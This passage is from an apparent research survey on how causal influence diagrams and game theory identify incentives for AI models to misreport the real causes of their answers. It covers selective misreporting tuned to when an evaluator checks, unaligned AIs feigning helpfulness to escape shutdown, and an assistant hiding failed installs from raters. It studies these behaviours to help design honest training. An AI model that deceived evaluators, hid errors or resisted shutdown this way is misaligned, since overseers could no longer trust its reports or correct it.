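Value of information for the evaluator's evidence is therefore a warning sign of selective misreporting. In the 2019 preprint on single decisions, Everitt and colleagues proposed using incentive analysis to find which information needs extra protection, and in this example the evaluator's evidence needs it. The danger is greatest when checking is good enough that honesty earns more reward than a false claim but still misses many cases. Above the threshold, seeing the evidence is worth 0.14 × (1 − *a*) to the model, which falls to zero when the evaluator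 always learns the real cause. Below the threshold, it is worth 0.26*a* and reduces the number of false claims, because a model that would have claimed the merits every time now admits to the hint when the evaluator knows about it. The evaluator gains little from those admissions because they only confirm what the evidence already showed.

The real cause also still has a response incentive, because whenever the evaluator has evidence, changing the real cause changes that evidence, and the model changes its explanation to match. But the influence now runs only along C→O→E. Once the model observes O, fixing O and E closes every path from C to the reward, so C is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction deletes C→E. The model responds to the real cause only through the evidence the evaluator sees, so observing C directly as well doesn't help it earn more reward. A response incentive on C can therefore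 coexist with lying, even though the same incentive went with honesty when the model couldn't observe the evidence.

If the model doesn't observe the evidence, it might still be able to predict which explanations the evaluator will check, for example because checks are more common on certain types of question. Its best strategy is then to explain honestly when it predicts a check and to claim the merits otherwise. If it predicts checks perfectly, it again earns 0.93. This version does require access to C, because the model needs information about what the check would find.

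Training can produce this kind of selectivity in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The models targeted vulnerable users rather than unchecked explanations, but the manipulation was similarly hard to detect from average behaviour.

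The two ways of responding to C match a distinction in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In its example, a system that guards a diamond predicts what a camera will show, and a *reporter* trained on human answers tells the owners whether the diamond is safe. The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. If a thief tampers with the camera well enough to fool that person, only the direct translator reports it. Training favours the human simulator when the human labels contain mistakes, because the simulator copies them. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters do equally well in training, and it isn't obvious which one training would find.

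In the worked example, the evaluator's ignorance has the same role as those mistakes. At *a* = 0.5, a model that reports the real cause earns a reward of 0.86, and one that fits its explanation to the evaluator's evidence earns 0.93. Unlike the human simulator, the second model also picks whichever explanation earns more reward when the evidence doesn't indicate a cause. At *a* = 1, the two policies give identical explanations and both earn 0.86. If checks later became less frequent, their explanations would differ, and the earlier rewards would not have favoured the honest policy.

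*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), the closest published application of influence diagrams to this problem, reaches a general version of that conclusion. Its diagram shows a system that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements in a weather report, which the system and its developers both see, but the developers never observe the sunshine itself, so no arrow runs from it to the reward. As in the explanation problem with O→E, the test for value of information shows that once the system has the measurements, it would gain nothing in training from seeing the sun. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even if the feedback during training is always correct. The system might instead have learned to give answers that people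 would judge to be true. The theorem does not show how often training would produce such a dishonest system.

A reward can require explanations to track an internal state without requiring them to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method in which one network describes a language model's internal activations in English and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The describer's reward depends on how close the reconstruction is, so a description that ignored the activations would score badly. But a high score shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations. A describer that swapped the words "hint" and "merits" throughout could score just as well if the reconstructor had learned the same swap. The method's developers counter this by starting from human-readable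 summaries and penalising departures from that style, which keeps the English fluent but doesn't check each claim. The evaluator in the worked example takes words in their ordinary sense and compares them with the real cause, so honest explanations earn more reward above the threshold.

### A model without access to its own reasons

Every honest policy so far, except admitting what the evaluator already knows, relies on the link C→E. That link is missing when the model has no access to the real cause.

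When the model also can't see the evaluator's evidence, it has nothing to base its explanation on. Its best policy is to claim the merits every time, which earns 1 − 0.4*a*. Always crediting the hint would earn 0.3 − 1.04*a*, which is worse at every level of checking. No path leads from C to the explanation, so the graph rules out a response incentive on C.

It also rules out concealment, which requires access to the real cause. At *a* = 0.5 the model still gives a false explanation 20 percent of the time, and the evaluator catches half of those. These explanations are confabulations, perhaps made habitual by reward during training. The model also still has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict, so an analyst can't use that incentive to tell concealment from confabulation.

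More checking makes honesty the best policy for a model with access to C once *a* exceeds 0.35. A model without access still claims the merits even at *a* = 1, where its expected reward has fallen to 0.6, because it can't identify its false claims. The diagram admits value of information for C, and at *a* = 0.5 access would be worth 0.06. Training might therefore favour developing such access if the model's architecture allows it, but the graph doesn't show whether it does.

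Letting the model answer "I don't know" gives a model without access an accurate option, but can also lead a model with access to give that answer falsely. A model without access will choose it only if its reward exceeds 1 − 0.4*a*, or 0.8 at *a* = 0.5. At that reward, a model *with* access would also choose it whenever the hint was the cause, since crediting the hint has a reward of only 0.3. This false statement is harder to catch than a false claim about the cause, because learning the real cause doesn't show whether the model knew it.

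A model can also use the evaluator's evidence in place of access to its own reasons. With the link O→E but not C→E, it can attribute its answer to the hint when the evaluator has found the hint, and to the merits otherwise. It then gives the same explanations as a model with both links and earns the same 0.93 at *a* = 0.5. False claims by the model with both links might be concealment, but those by the model without access to C can't be, even though the diagram admits a response incentive on C in both cases.

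### When training also shapes the answer

The model would do better if the merits always caused its answers, because it could then claim them truthfully every time and earn 1. At *a* = 0.5, the value of control over C is therefore 1 − 0.86 = 0.14 for a model that has access but can't see the evidence. In the single-decision diagram, the model can't act on this because the answer came first and no path leads from E back to C. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the real cause.

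That changes if one trained policy produces both the answer and the explanation, as when a developer trains a single language model on whole responses. Rewarding the explanation can then alter how the model answers. The analyst can represent this by adding an earlier decision, A, about whether to follow the hint or work the question out, with an arrow from A to C. Everitt and colleagues mention that one way to analyse such cases with single-decision tools is to fix the policy for the later decision and analyse the earlier one. With the explanation policy fixed, the path A→C→O→V→U runs from the earlier decision through the real cause to the reward. The graph now admits instrumental control incentives on both C and O.

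The incentive on C may be just what the developer wants. Suppose the model can work out an answer on a question where it would otherwise follow the hint. At *a* = 0.5, following the hint costs it the following amounts of explanation reward:

- nothing, if the evaluator has no evidence
- 0.35, if the model can see the evaluator's evidence
- 0.7, if it has access to C but can't see the evidence
- 1, if it has neither and always claims the merits

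The model will still follow the hint if doing so gains it more elsewhere, for instance in accuracy on questions where the expert is usually right. Rewarding confessions also has a drawback. A reward of 0.8 for "hint" makes honesty the best policy from *a* = 0.1 upwards, but a model with access that can't see the evidence then loses only 0.2 by following the hint.

The incentive on O is more worrying, because the model could also protect its reward by answering in a way that leaves less evidence. If the evaluator gets its evidence from reading the model's working, the model might learn to write working that looks independent of the hint. The graph allows for both responses and can't show which one training would produce.

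Analysing both decisions together is harder, because the multi-decision test for value of information requires a soluble diagram. This two-decision diagram is soluble if the explanation observes C, because the best explanation given C doesn't depend on the answering rule. Without the link C→E, the diagram isn't soluble, because the best explanation depends on the answering rule and the best answering rule depends on how the model will explain itself. For example, if the answering rule always followed the hint and *a* were 0.5, claiming the merits would earn 0 on average and crediting the hint would earn 0.3. The test of van Merwijk and colleagues therefore doesn't cover a jointly trained model that lacks access to its own reasons.

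### Graph patterns and what they imply

The first four patterns in the table treat the answer as fixed. The last column gives the best policy and its expected reward at *a* = 0.5.

| Pattern | What the graph permits | What the graph excludes | Best policy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence: C→E→V→U only | Instrumental control of V, by true or false explanations | Response incentive on C; value of information for C; value of control over C | Always claim the merits (1.00) |
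| Evidence the model can't see: add C→O→V | Response incentive on C; value of information for C and O | Instrumental control of C or O | Honesty (0.86) |
| Evidence the model can see: add O→E as well | Response incentive on C through O; selective misreporting | Value of information for C; instrumental control of C or O | Credit the hint only when the evidence reveals it (0.93) |
| No access and no sight of the evidence: C→O→V, without C→E or O→E | Value of information for C and O; false explanations | Response incentive on C; concealment | Always claim the merits (0.80) |
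| One policy for answer and explanation: add A→C, keeping O | Instrumental control of C and O | Neither better answers nor better-hidden hints | Depends on what following the hint gains elsewhere |

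## Incentives to deceive when the evaluator reasons back

In the worked example, the evaluator's way of judging was fixed. A real evaluator may notice that the model's explanation cites the merits every time and stop believing it, and then that explanation earns less reward. Allowing for this makes the problem a game between the model and the evaluator.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes existing work on incentives as limited to one agent making one decision. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) is an early attempt to go beyond that setting. It defines an incentive to deceive another player, and this definition sometimes gives different results from the graphical tests.

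### The shutdown game

A multi-agent influence diagram has the usual three kinds of node, but each decision and each utility belongs to a particular player. It becomes a multi-agent influence *model* once the analyst adds the possible values of each node and the probabilities for every node except the decisions. Each player chooses a policy, and a policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give that player higher expected utility, given the other players' policies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by being the only one to change policy.

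In the main example, an AI is either aligned with a human's preferences or not, with equal probability. Let H be this hidden fact (V in the paper's notation), with 1 for aligned and −1 for unaligned. The AI, S, knows H and chooses whether to help humans (D_S = 1) or not (−1). The human, T, sees the choice but not the type, and either leaves the AI running (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (−1). The payoffs are

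U_S = H·D_S + 10·D_T

U_T = H·D_T.

The AI gets a payoff of 1 for acting in line with its type and 10 for not being shut down. The human wants to keep aligned AIs and shut down unaligned ones.

Suppose the AI helps only if it is aligned. The human's best response is to shut down any AI that doesn't help. Against such a human, an unaligned AI earns 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing to help and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping, so it should help. Once every AI helps, the human can't infer an AI's type from its help. The human then expects 0 from either choice, so leaving helpful AIs running is still a best response, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

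This result depends on the even odds that an AI is aligned. If only 40 percent of AIs were aligned and every AI helped, the human would do better to shut them all down. With these payoffs, the only equilibrium is then a mixed one in which aligned AIs always help, unaligned AIs help two-thirds of the time, and the human leaves a helpful AI running one time in ten. An unaligned AI's expected payoff falls from 9 to −9. An aligned AI's expected payoff also falls, from 11 to −7, because the human can't tell it apart from an unaligned AI that helps.

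A human might also test the AI before relying on it. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies a principal who cannot restrict or punish a possibly misaligned agent, but can run tests that resemble the real task and use the results to decide whether to deploy it.

### From influence to deception

Ward and colleagues build up their definition in three steps, each of which applies at a particular equilibrium.

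1. The AI has an *influence incentive* on a variable if the variable would have behaved differently had the AI used some policy that is worse for it, whichever best responses the other players then made.
2. It has a *signalling incentive* about H if it has an influence incentive on the target's decision, but would have none at any equilibrium of a modified game in which the target observes H.
3. It has a *deception incentive* about H if it has a signalling incentive and the target's decision differs from the one the target would make if it observed H while the AI's policy stayed the same.

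In both the second and third steps, the analyst adds an information link from the hidden fact to the target's decision and compares the target's behaviour with and without the link. The test for value of information also adds a link, but compares utilities instead of behaviour.

In the shutdown game, the naive policy is worse for the AI than always helping. If the AI used it, the human would shut down half of all AIs instead of none, so the AI has an influence incentive on the human's decision. If the human could see the AI's type, the decision would match the type whatever the AI did, and the influence incentive would disappear. The AI therefore has a signalling incentive in the original game. It also has a deception incentive, because a human who could see the AI's type would shut down the unaligned AIs that now survive.

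"Signalling" is a slightly odd term here, since the human learns nothing from the AI's equilibrium behaviour, but the definition is meant to include incentives to keep a signal uninformative.

None of the three steps mentions beliefs or intentions. Ward and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to AI systems without a dispute about whether they have either. They took some inspiration from *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021).

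### Truthful policies

A policy is *truthful* about H if the target acts as though it had observed H, whichever best responses the other players make. Ward and colleagues prove that, in a two-player game, an AI with a signalling incentive has a deception incentive if and only if its policy is not truthful.

If a policy is truthful, there is no deception incentive, however many players there are. A truthful policy leaves the target acting as an informed target would, which contradicts the third step of the definition. With two players, the converse also holds. If there is no deception incentive, the target already behaves like an informed target, so it earns as much as an informed target could. Every other best response to the same policy earns the same amount, so an informed target might also choose it, and the policy is therefore truthful. This second argument fails with a third player,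 because the AI's policy may convey the truth at the actual equilibrium but not if the third player chooses a different best response.

Truthfulness in this sense depends on a message's effect, not its wording. A model that always swapped the words "hint" and "merits" would still have a truthful policy, because an evaluator who best responds to the policy would swap them back. The theorem also doesn't require the AI to know the truth, which matters in the third game.

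A second theorem states that if the AI affects the target's utility only through the target's decision, no AI policy gives the target more utility than a truthful one. This is because a player who can ignore an observation can't be made worse off by having it. In the shutdown game, the human would get 1 every time with a truthful AI but gets 0 on average at the equilibrium. The paper writes the theorem's condition as a conditional independence, but it has to be read as a claim about causal influence, because an honest AI's actions are also evidence about its type. The condition fails when honesty itself lowers the target's utility, for example when a long explanation takes time to read.

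### An answer nobody can understand

Ward and colleagues adapt their second game, SmartVault, from the guarded-diamond example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The AI sees whether the diamond is in the vault. It can either state this plainly or give a prediction in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and it is rewarded only for the coordinates. The human sees the output, guesses whether the diamond is there, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess.

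At every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates and the human learns nothing, so the human guesses right half the time. If the AI had made plain statements, the human would have guessed right every time, so the AI has an influence incentive. A human who could see into the vault would guess right whatever the AI did, so the AI also has a signalling incentive. Because that human would guess differently from one who can't see into the vault, there is also a deception incentive.

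The graphical test leads to the opposite conclusion. If the analyst fixes the human's policy, the human's guess becomes a chance node. Arrows run from the AI's output to the guess and from the output to the AI's reward, but none runs from the guess to the reward. The AI therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the guess, and its effect on the human is a side effect.

Both results reverse if the AI instead earns 1 whenever the human guesses correctly. At the equilibrium where the AI speaks plainly and the human believes it, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the guess and no deception incentive.

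Someone who has to rely on explanations has good reason to prefer the game definition when an explanation is unintelligible. The AI knew where the diamond was and could have said so in words the human understood, and the human would then have acted differently. Ward and colleagues also defend their broad definition on safety grounds, because a guarantee against every failure to signal the truth gives more assurance than a guarantee against lies alone.

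However, the AI gains nothing from the human's mistakes, since it would earn just as much if the human happened to guess right every time. The human need not believe anything false either, because they know they can't read the coordinates and that their guess is no better than a coin toss. Ward and colleagues suggest that a control incentive might distinguish intentional deception from deception as a side effect.

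"Uninformative" seems a better word than "deceptive" for an explanation like this. The remedy also differs, because there is no path through the human's mistake for a designer to cut. The designer has to add a reward for being understood instead. Kenton and colleagues point out that explainability isn't automatic, and that language agents need incentives to give true and useful explanations of their behaviour.

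Two features of SmartVault limit how far its lesson applies to self-explanation. The first is that "accurate prediction" is a single action, the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the human can't learn anything about the diamond by studying it. Real coordinates would vary with the diamond's position, so an evaluator with enough time and good tools might decode them, which would remove the deception incentive.

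The AI's reward also bypasses the human entirely, whereas a model that explains itself usually earns its reward through the evaluator's verdict. If an evaluator took dense, unreadable explanations as a sign of careful reasoning and scored them highly, the model would benefit from the mistake. It would then have an instrumental control incentive on the verdict as well as a deception incentive.

### Hiding what the AI does not know

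In the third game, an AI and a human are part of a nuclear command system. An intelligence report indicates whether another country is about to attack. The AI hasn't read the report, but it decides whether the human can read it. The human wants to launch only if an attack is coming, and the AI always wants to prevent a launch.

Suppose the report indicates an attack with probability 0.3. Without the report, the human assumes there is no attack and never launches. With it, the human would launch 30 percent of the time, so the AI withholds it. The human's expected utility falls from 1 to 0.4, and the AI has a deception incentive. If the probability were 0.7, a human without the report would always launch. The AI would then have no deception incentive, because revealing the report would prevent a launch in the 30 percent of cases where it indicates no attack.

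Even a model with no access to the real cause of its answer might be able to talk the evaluator out of rerunning the question without the hint. The worked example ruled this out by having no arrow from the explanation to the evidence. The model does better without the check if the evaluator would otherwise assume that the merits caused the answer. If the evaluator would instead assume that the hint did, the model does better to encourage the check.

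Ward and colleagues distinguish a *truthful* agent, which accurately signals the facts, from an *honest* one, which accurately signals its own observations. Defining deception by honesty would exclude the nuclear case, because the AI never observed the report. They warn that honesty is also a weaker guarantee, since a system could satisfy some versions of it by manipulating its own beliefs.

The nuclear game is an instance of a pattern that Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, called revealing-denying. They asked what has to be true of a game for a player to care which decision it makes. If all the distinctions that players' strategies make really matter, then four patterns cover every case:

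- *direct effect*, where the decision affects the player's own payoff without going through anyone else
- *manipulation*, where it changes what another player wants to do
- *signalling*, where it conveys something the player knows
- *revealing-denying*, where it controls whether another player finds out something the first player may not know

They also show that whenever one of the patterns is present, some payoffs and probabilities make the player care. This resembles the completeness results for single decisions and has the same limitation. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) describes an algorithm that lists the patterns in a given graph. In its example of a principal and an agent who interact repeatedly, the agent's effort signals its type, and the principal's first offer can draw out information about that type for use in the second round.

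In SmartVault, the AI cares about its decision only because of the decision's direct effect on its reward. The patterns describe a player's reasons for caring about a decision, so on this point they agree with the graphical test.

Revealing information can be as manipulative as withholding it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player who chooses the option with the best guaranteed payoff. In one small game, another player reveals something that raises the guaranteed payoff of one option. The cautious player switches to that option, and the player who revealed the information gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

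### How much an explanation can convey

In economics, *cheap talk* refers to messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify. The theory began with Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows the value of some quantity and sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. At equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct version, so the theorem still holds.

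In a standard example, the merits contributed some share between 0 and 1 to a model's answer, with every value equally likely. The evaluator wants to estimate the share accurately, but the model's reward is highest when the estimate is 0.1 above the truth. The model can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would always add a little, but it can credibly report whether the share is above or below 0.3. The evaluator then estimates the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the true share is 0.3, the model's reward would be highest at an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so both reports earn the same reward. Reporting "below" earns more when the share is lower than 0.3, and reporting "above" earns more when it is higher. If the reward were highest at an estimate 0.25 or more above the truth, the evaluator could learn nothing from any report.

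According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything; when their interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives each player the same payoff as *babbling*, in which messages carry no information.

The hint example is close to the second extreme, because the model's reward favors the same verdict whatever caused its answer. Suppose the evaluator has no evidence and gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, and the model's rewards are the same as in the worked example. If one explanation led to a verdict of "merits" more often than another, the model would always give that explanation, and the evaluator would learn nothing from it. The evaluator therefore concludes "merits" in all cases at every equilibrium, and is wrong in the 20 percent of cases where the hint was the cause.

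Under the 2022 definition, whether a model that always claims the merits in this game has a deception incentive depends on what the evaluator *would* do if the model credited the hint, which never happens. This awkward result follows from the definitions but is not in the paper. If the evaluator would believe the admission, admitting the hint would lower the model's reward, and all three steps of the definition hold. If the evaluator would disregard it and conclude "merits" anyway, every explanation earns 1. There is then no worse policy for the first step to use as a comparison, so the model has no influence incentive and therefore no deception incentive, even though its explanations and the evaluator's mistakes are the same as in the first case.

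The result makes some sense, since a model gains nothing by misleading an evaluator who ignores what it says. But it means an analyst can't find the deception incentive from the players' behaviour alone. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that such games often have many equilibria and plan to use stricter concepts to select among them. One is subgame perfection, which Vonk (2026) describes in *From inference to influence* as a way to exclude threats that a rational player would have no reason to carry out. It doesn't help here, because the evaluator never knows the real cause, so no part of the game can stand alone as a subgame. Another is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it leaves open what the evaluator should believe after an admission that never occurs in equilibrium.

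*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds a monitor that sees the agent's whole run and requires the monitor to judge reliably even in situations that would not arise at equilibrium.

The hint example is no longer pure cheap talk once the evaluator can check the explanation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, in which a player can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. If the evaluator sometimes catches and penalises a misleading explanation, the game is between the two, and the probability of a check and the size of the penalty determine where it falls.

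### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the evaluator has worked out the model's policy. The human in the shutdown game knows that every AI helps, and the evaluator in the explanation game knows that one claim in five is false. Neither overestimates the AI on average, but both lose because they can't tell the good cases from the bad ones.

People who rate language models probably know much less than this about the policy they are rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and training pushes the model towards high reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of what the model did. In the paper's setup, a person forms a belief about what happened from what they can observe,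 and tends to choose whichever run seems better given that belief. The algorithm wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, so it learns how good each run looks instead of how good it is.

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best with the policy that really is best, and define two failures.

*Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy looks better than the best policy and people overestimate it by more, on average. *Overjustification* occurs when a policy is worse than the best policy but people underestimate it by less, on average. For example, suppose a PhD student has an hour a week with an adviser. If the student spends the whole hour on a detailed account of last week's work, the adviser is better informed but has no time left to discuss what to do next.

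They prove that if the two policies really differ, in that neither is best by the other's standard, then the one that looks best must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The argument is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

The policy that looks best to the evaluator has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. So the evaluator either overestimates this policy more than the truly best one, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

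In one example, an AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package. The person rating its work sees only a log. The assistant can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. A person who thinks hidden failures are unlikely gives such a log a fairly good rating, so training favours hiding the errors. A sufficiently suspicious person rates it badly enough to remove the advantage. In simulations, the assistant's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion that Lang and colleagues had calculated.

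When the algorithm had a correct model of what the person believes, the assistant learned the best policy in three of four test settings, which it had not done under ordinary RLHF. In the fourth, it still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the person's choices can't show how they would value each case.

Either failure could occur in self-explanation. A model that followed a hint but claims it chose the answer on its merits makes the evaluator overestimate its reasoning. A model that did work the answer out might spend pages proving it at the expense of something more useful, in which case the truth is no longer best for the evaluator. Lang and colleagues also show that a policy may hide bad luck, meaning outcomes it couldn't control. Similarly, by the time a model explains itself, it can no longer control whether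 a hint caused its answer.

Their analysis doesn't apply directly to self-explanation, though, because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment and excludes AIs that tell people what happened. To apply it, an analyst would have to count the text of the explanation as part of the state.

Lang and colleagues write that the gap between apparent and true value would close if the person knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, though they call this unrealistic. Such a person would not systematically overestimate the AI, so deceptive inflation would disappear, but the AI could still have a deception incentive in the sense of Ward and colleagues. Which analysis fits better depends on how quickly the evaluator adapts. A team of raters with fixed guidelines is closer to the evaluator in the CUDA example, while an experienced auditor who has seen thousands of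 a model's explanations is closer to the evaluator at equilibrium.

Both analyses assume that the AI finds the best policy available to it. The survey *AI Deception* criticises game-theoretic accounts for assuming full rationality and for overlooking non-strategic sources of deception, such as overfitting and training artifacts.

### An agent that is unsure about its evaluator

The forum post *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* proposes an agent that values the evaluator's judgement only as information. The agent tries to maximise the evaluator's utility function, which it doesn't know, applied to the true state of the world. It assumes that the evaluator started with unknown beliefs about the world, updates them on what both of them see, and rewards the agent according to how good the evaluator thinks the state is. The post conjectures that such an agent would not try to deceive. The better the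 evaluator understands the state, the more its rewards reveal about what it values, so the agent has a reason to keep the evaluator well informed.

A reader of the post worked through a small example of learning from rewards. The agent can move to any state numbered from 0 to 10, and the evaluator is equally likely to value high numbers or to dislike them. An agent that always does the same thing gets an average reward of 0 over the two possibilities. An agent gets an average reward of 5 if it moves to state 5, looks at the reward, and then moves to state 10 if the reward was positive or state 0 if it was negative.

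Another reader asked how deception was possible when the evaluator sees everything the agent sees. The author replied that the two may interpret what they see differently. For example, an evaluator might think it very unlikely that anyone had manufactured its observations. The author described a case in which the agent could exploit such a mistaken belief and receive a reward of 10 four times out of five, for a state that only looked like the best one. The agent would not do this, because its objective is the value of the true state.

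A more serious objection was that the evaluator may also have a reason to deceive. The agent acts on its own beliefs, which may differ from the evaluator's, so a rational evaluator might give misleading rewards to steer the agent towards the policy the evaluator thinks best. The author agreed, and doubted that there is always a pair of policies in which each is optimal given the other, but thought that a human would be wise to report honestly instead of assuming they knew something the AI didn't. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) partly supports this. In its assistance game, a human reports preferences to an AI that aims to maximise the human's payoffs, and the honest report is always the human's best choice. However, this removes the motive to misreport only if the AI pursues what the human would choose, which it may not do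 if the two disagree about the facts, as in the objection.

A third worry was that nobody had precisely defined the evaluator or agreed on what it means to deceive an evaluator less capable than the agent. The author answered that the agent's design doesn't use the concept of deception, so a poor definition could invalidate the argument about the agent without changing the agent's behavior.

The post offers a conjecture without a proof. Its argument also depends on the agent having further decisions to make, since information about the evaluator's values is useless to an agent with no choices left. A model that gives a single explanation at the end of its task doesn't have this reason to inform the evaluator, but it has no reason to mislead the evaluator either. The design also removes V→U, the arrow that causes trouble in the explanation problem, but a developer who trains a language model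 on an evaluator's scores restores it.

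## From incentive to intention

The incentive tests and the deception incentive both describe what an arrangement rewards, but not why a particular system chose as it did. Definitions of intention are meant to capture that reason, using causal models, expected utility and counterfactual questions.

### Fixing an outcome to find a reason

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from an agent's *epistemic state*, which consists of the probabilities the agent assigns to different causal models and circumstances, and the utility it assigns to each way things could turn out. On their account, an agent intended an *action* if it had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to do better. A person who has an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so they do not intend the seizure.

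Intending an *outcome* is harder to define. The basic idea is that the agent would not have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome, but this definition fails in two kinds of case.

Suppose a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer because surgery is the only chance of survival, and the patient dies. The doctor would not have operated if surgery made no difference to survival, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore ask first which variables the agent intended to affect, and then which value of those variables the agent intended. The intended value must be the best for the agent among those the agent thought possible. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, and the intended value was survival.

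In the other case, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If Rufus were sure to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The basic idea therefore implies that he intends neither death. The remedy is to look for a minimal *set* of variables such that, if they already had the values the bomb would give them, not planting it would be at least as good for Louis. Here the set contains both deaths. If Louis valued only Rufus's death, the set would contain only that death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

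An analyst who uses this definition has to make two choices that affect the answer. One is the *reference set*, the alternatives to compare with the agent's action. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress her.

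Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the causal model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. Two analysts who chose different variables could therefore agree on everything a language model did and still disagree about what it intended.

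### Several reasons and particular settings

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues adapt this approach to influence diagrams. By their test, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Bob therefore burned down his garage intending to get the insurance money but not to destroy Alice's car, even if he knew that the fire would destroy it. Lawyers sometimes call a near-certain side effect *indirectly* intended, but this test covers only direct intention.

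Intention covers means as well as ends. If a robot's plan for fetching coffee requires it to obtain the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, the robot intends all three. If any of these steps were sure to happen anyway, the robot could skip it.

People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be enough. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. As with Louis and the bomb, an outcome is intended under the refined definition if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that would make keeping the money just as good if she were sure to get them anyway. The three benefits belong to such a set, but joining the mailing list doesn't, because guaranteeing it wouldn't make keeping the money a better option.

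The definition of intention also has to exclude results that come about by luck. Suppose a spy signals to enemy submarines to lure them into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. When the mines are in the east, the spy intends the submarines to go east. But sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to sail into the mines, the spy gets the desired result without intentionally causing it, because it would have happened whatever the spy had sent. The definition therefore guarantees an outcome only in certain *settings*, each an assignment of values to all the background variables, and requires the set of settings to be minimal too.

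Formally, suppose the agent follows policy π, and let π̂ be an alternative from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable in a given setting if the variable belongs to some set Y, the setting belongs to the collection W chosen for that variable, and

𝔼_π[U] ≤ 𝔼_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}],

where no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings W, the variables in Y took the values that π would have given them.

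The settings also correct a fault that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues find in the 2018 definition. Suppose a recommender system shows a user addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the system, but the system cannot influence whether this happens. Because the 2018 definition selects the best possible value, it implies that the system intends the sleeping user's viewing and not the ordinary viewing that the videos were chosen to produce. The 2024 definition reverses both results. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's *own* causal model.

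The agent's own model can be wrong. In another story, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are two people, so he does not kill his uncle intentionally.

### One graphical criterion for two notions

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable only if a directed path runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's utility. They also prove that for every graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the agent intend an outcome of the variable. The existence of such a path is also the criterion for an instrumental control incentive.

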